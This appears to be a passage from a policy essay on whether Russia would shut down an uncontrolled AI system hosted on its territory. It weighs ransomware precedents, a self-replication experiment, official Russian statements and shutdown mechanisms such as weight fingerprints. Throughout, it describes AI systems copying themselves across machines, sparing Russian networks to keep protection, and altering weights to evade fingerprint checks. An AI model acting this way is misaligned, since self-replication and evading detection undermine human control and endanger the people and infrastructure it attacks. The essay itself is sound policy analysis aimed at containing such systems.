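An uncontrolled system is less useful to the state than one it controls, but officials may not notice in time that they are losing control, because the loss can be gradual. A system might do nine of its ten tasks correctly while copying itself to other machines, and its managers might treat the copying as a fault to fix next week. They would also have reason to play the problem down, since whoever reports it may have to explain how it happened. In a state laboratory, these failures to recognize or report the problem seem more likely to delay a response than a deliberate Kremlin decision to keep a dangerous system.

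Deniability would be a reason to keep the system running only if Russia wanted the attacks. Hakmeh and colleagues point out that international law sets a high threshold for holding a state responsible for what private hackers do, so Russia often escapes responsibility for their attacks. If an AI system carried out an attack, Moscow could say, perhaps truthfully, that neither the state nor any Russian had ordered it. But Moscow could say the same after switching the machine off. A quiet shutdown would probably make the denial easier to maintain, because each further attack would give foreign investigators more evidence.

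Corrupt protection is a stronger reason for the St Petersburg gang. An officer who takes its money has a strong motive to deliberately lose a foreign request. But this protection is local and fragile. The FSB major in Perm did not stop another agency from arresting his clients. If the gang's model caused an international crisis, people far above the officer would get involved, and he could no longer keep them away. He could still delay action for the first few days, when it would be most useful. A copy on a stranger's server would have no such protector unless it had money and found someone to pay bribes for it.

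Finally, Russia has suffered little for sheltering criminals. Sanctions and indictments fell mostly on individuals and companies. Officials in Moscow might expect an AI incident to bring another round of sanctions, which would have little effect on people who don't travel abroad. That could be a serious miscalculation, because ransomware gangs took money from one company or hospital at a time, and governments mostly treated the attacks as crime. An AI system that threatened many countries at once could lead governments to consider measures they never seriously considered over REvil.

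### Why Russia might switch it off

Ransomware can spare Russians by checking a computer's keyboard settings. A gang could tell an AI model to spare Russians too, but it couldn't be sure that an uncontrolled system would obey. Such a system, looking for chips, money or passwords, might take them from Russian companies as readily as from American ones. If it did, it would lose the protection that Russian cybercriminals had mainly because they spared Russians.

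The Russian leadership already takes AI attacks seriously. Putin said in the November speech that AI incidents were increasing severalfold worldwide and that specialists called the previous month "black October," according to Interfax's *Президент России призвал избежать лишних запретов и блокировок*. Vedomosti's *Путин призвал защитить критическую инфраструктуру от инцидентов с ИИ* (2026) cites figures from Positive Technologies, a Russian security company, which counted 1.7 million intrusion attempts using AI in the third quarter of 2026, about five times as many as in the second. Their share of all threats also grew about fivefold, from 1.1 to 5.6 percent, so the total number of threats hardly changed. Attackers seem to have been adding AI to attacks they would have made anyway. It is unclear how many of the attempts were in Russia, and Positive Technologies benefits from alarming figures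 because it sells protection.

An AI system capable of planning could work out, as the gangs did, that it was safer to leave Russian networks alone for as long as it needed Russian servers. The argument that Russia would act because the system harmed Russians is therefore weaker for a careful system than for a reckless one, and the careful system is probably more dangerous. The authorities might also see no harm at first if the system was only copying itself or working on software.

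Large computing sites are also harder to overlook. Barnett notes that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few big data centres. A Russian site with 10,000 advanced chips would need many megawatts of electricity, so the grid company would know about it, and the security services probably would too. Moscow could not plausibly claim for long that it couldn't find the site. But officials also need a reason to act. Media Land was a registered company with a named director, and it still traded for years. And a system that fits on two servers would not need a large site.

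Third, Russia has acted when its own interests suffered. It jailed the founders of the drug market Hydra and raided Aeza over another drug market. But Hydra had operated for years by then, and most of Aeza's network stayed online after the arrests. If Russia took similarly long to act against an uncontrolled AI system, its eventual action would make little difference.

These arguments suggest that Russia's response would depend on who operates the server. Russia would probably let a stranger's infected server be unplugged once somebody competent knew about it. It would probably tolerate a gang that used a model only against foreigners. The precedents are of little use for a state project, where I would expect secrecy and a slow, confused effort to regain control rather than prompt cooperation or deliberate shelter.

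### Months for an arrest, hours for a copy

The FSB raided REvil's members 196 days after the Kaseya attack. In Palisade's experiment with a chain of rented machines, each new copy of the AI model took about 54 minutes on average.

If a Russian official dealt with a foreign warning within one eight-hour working day, which would be extraordinarily fast, a single chain copying at the experiment's pace would already have added eight copies. If every copy also kept making new ones, the number would double about every 54 minutes and reach 256 after eight doublings. Real copying would be much slower, because few machines are such easy targets. But even if each doubling took a week, the number would double 28 times in 196 days, so the supply of suitable machines would limit the spread long before the Russian police did.

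Russia could act faster than this comparison suggests. Before the REvil raids, investigators had to identify 14 people and gather evidence for a court, but unplugging a server requires neither. The Russian state can also interfere with internet traffic without arresting anyone. A 2019 law requires carriers to install equipment that lets the communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, filter traffic centrally, and in March 2021 Roskomnadzor used it to slow down Twitter across the country. The regulator could presumably block a server's address within hours of an order. The AI system would still be running, but the block would make it harder for the system to attack anyone or send out copies of itself before the police arrived.

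Most of the delay would therefore come before the order. Foreign investigators would have to trace the system to Russia, decide what they could reveal, and find someone in Moscow willing to listen, who would then have to persuade someone with the power to act. Mutual legal assistance would be little help, because it is designed to collect evidence for trials and is badly suited to stopping a system that spreads while officials consider the request.

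### What Russian officials say about AI risk

Russia's position has changed since the UN Security Council first discussed AI in July 2023. Russia's Permanent Mission to the UN said then that the technology was at an early stage and the council was not an obvious place to discuss it. In September 2025 the mission's deputy head, Dmitry Polyansky, told the council that a race to develop a technology "not yet fully known or controllable" could create existential risks for humanity, according to TASS's *Russia’s permanent mission to UN warns of existential risks for humanity*. He blamed the ambition to outpace geopolitical rivals.

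Russian diplomats also endorse human control of AI, though usually while complaining about the United States. In October 2026 Alexander Alimov, a deputy foreign minister, objected to the Trump administration's use of "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence." He saw the new term as part of an American drive for technological dominance, according to Sputnik's *Russia Concerned About US Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Prime's fuller Russian version, *Москва озабочена переименованием США понятия "суперинтеллект"* (2026), reports that he also called it a departure from the principle of keeping people in charge of important decisions.

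Alimov then listed Russia's principles: the sovereign equality of states, non-interference in their internal affairs, and AI developers' respect for national laws. He opposed "unilateral restrictions," which would include the export controls on chips, and said Russia paid special attention to cooperation on safe AI and on open-source models. The principle of non-interference is a problem in an emergency, because a government that applies it strictly can answer a warning about a system in its own laboratory by saying that the laboratory is an internal affair.

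Russia wants to discuss AI at the UN, but not necessarily in the Security Council. In September 2026 its UN mission said that the council's Western members might use their weight to impose a self-interested approach on everyone else, and that it preferred specialised bodies open to more countries, according to RAPSI's *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026). Two months later, a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. According to Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), the draft opposes a monopoly on AI by a few countries and companies and calls for wider access for developing countries. The full assembly was due to consider it in December.

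The resolution explicitly leaves out military AI. Mosregtoday's *Небензя: Россия не видит оснований для дополнительных ограничений «военного» ИИ*, relaying TASS, reports that Russia's UN ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, said existing international law is enough for weapons that use AI and Russia sees no convincing grounds for further preventive limits. He added that technology becomes a threat only in the wrong hands, but an uncontrolled AI system could be dangerous even if everyone who built it meant well.

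Putin came closer to the problem in a November speech, when he called for limits on what AI agents may do without a human and said Russia must itself control the safety and behaviour of its foundation models. He also warned against excessive bans. Such rules could make an accident in a Russian data centre less likely, but he was describing domestic regulation, with no role for foreign governments.

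No Russian official said in these statements what Moscow would do if an AI system on Russian soil were endangering other countries. Any forecast therefore has to rely on analogy and on Russia's apparent interests.

### Russia and the new crisis channels

The most concrete arrangement for AI emergencies is between the United States and China. Before Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the two governments discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to *AI leaders to brief UN*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. They then agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents, according to *США и Китай договорились создать канал связи по инцидентам с ИИ* (2026), on the Moscow news site m24.ru.

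The channel links only the US and China, so a warning about a server in Novosibirsk would have to reach Moscow some other way. It is unclear whether Russia has a similar arrangement with either country. The US and China build most of the strongest models, which is some reason to leave Russia out, but a copied model can run in countries that could never have trained it.

A wider reporting system doesn't look close. At the Security Council meeting of 23 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for international reporting of serious safety incidents. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for emergency response mechanisms, while the United States opposed a global regulatory body, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). The American objection doesn't rule out a reporting system, since reporting doesn't require a regulator.

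China might be a useful go-between. If Beijing had seen the American evidence through the new channel and been convinced, Moscow would find it harder to dismiss the warning as an American trick. But going through another government would take longer, and nobody appears to have agreed to do it.

### What could change the decision

Better evidence would help most when Russia has no reason to keep the system. An American agency could send the server's address, the times of the attacks and a fingerprint of the model, which is a short code computed from the file of weights. If a Russian technician computes the same code from the file on the server, he knows the two files match. He doesn't need to receive the American copy or learn how the Americans found the server. But changing even one number in the weights produces a different code, so a system that compressed or adjusted its weights would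 no longer match. A match also shows only which model is on the server, so the Americans would still have to explain why it is dangerous.

Somebody in Moscow has to be available at any hour to receive this evidence. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to send warnings about cyber incidents through the centres that already exchanged messages about nuclear weapons, but those centres have no authority over data centres. A useful contact for AI would need either the power to order a shutdown or direct access to someone who has it, and would need to have practised with foreign counterparts before an emergency. The contact would also need some protection from politics, since the cyber talks of 2021 ended after Russia invaded Ukraine.

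Russia might be more willing to accept a duty to act if it applied to both sides. A short text could require each state to disconnect the machine within a fixed number of hours of receiving agreed evidence, and to investigate afterwards. A state worried about false alarms could ask for compensation when a warning proved wrong. This arrangement would fit Alimov's language about sovereign equality, because Russian officials would do the work in Russia and American officials in the United States. But it would also oblige Washington to unplug American servers at Moscow's request. It is hard to imagine the present administration agreeing to that, especially as Trump told the UN in September that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI.

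For a large site, each side would want proof that the other had complied. Barnett suggests that, as a last resort under an agreement to restrain AI, states power off or disconnect their chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. Inspectors can check that servers have no power without seeing what is on the disks, so an inspection is less threatening than a search. It would still be hard to arrange at a military site, and it can't show that no copy of the AI system exists elsewhere.

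A foreign government could also pay to have the system switched off. The payment need not be large, because a company in Novosibirsk, for example, would keep its chips and could wipe its servers and use them again the next day. A bulletproof host might also give up a customer for money, though it would be wise to check that the customer hadn't moved to another machine. A state laboratory would mainly lose the system itself, and Moscow would probably want something political in return.

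Russia does make such deals, as the prisoner exchanges show. Defence24's *Russia aims to become an AI superpower* reports that Kirill Dmitriev, Putin's envoy for foreign investment, said at AI Journey that Chinese "and even American colleagues" were interested in joint projects, including data centres. That is only his account, but it suggests that Russia would find access to AI technology an attractive reward. Offering it would be rather perverse, since it would give more computing power to a country that had just lost control of some. If the payment were generous, governments would also learn that a dangerous system on their soil is worth money. Small payments for actual losses would avoid most of these problems.

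If Russia refused to help at all, other countries could act without it. Foreign carriers could cut the server's connection, and intelligence agencies could break into the server and delete the system or corrupt its files. Police and their partners did something similar to Bogachev's botnet and to REvil's servers, and Russia is not known to have retaliated for either. Hacking a server at a private host would probably cause no more trouble with Russia than those operations did.

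Breaking into a Russian state laboratory would be much riskier. Even if the intruders wanted only to stop the AI system, the Russians who discovered them might think they were preparing an attack on military networks, particularly if the laboratory worked for the armed forces. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states tell each other in advance which steps would follow which provocation, and that they build AI sites far from cities so that an attack on one would kill fewer people. Both measures would reduce the danger of a misunderstanding, but officials have not announced any such arrangement between Russia and the West.

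Physical attack is the least credible threat. Barnett thinks diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might be enough to manage a small number of states that refuse to let others track their chips. But Russia has already lived with heavy sanctions for years, and it has nuclear weapons. A threat to bomb a Russian data centre would be believable only if leaving it alone looked worse than war with Russia, and Moscow might not share that judgement until too late. Threatening early could also backfire by confirming Russian suspicions that the warning was a pretext. A private warning, with evidence that Russian engineers can check themselves, is therefore the sensible first step, even for a government preparing to use force.
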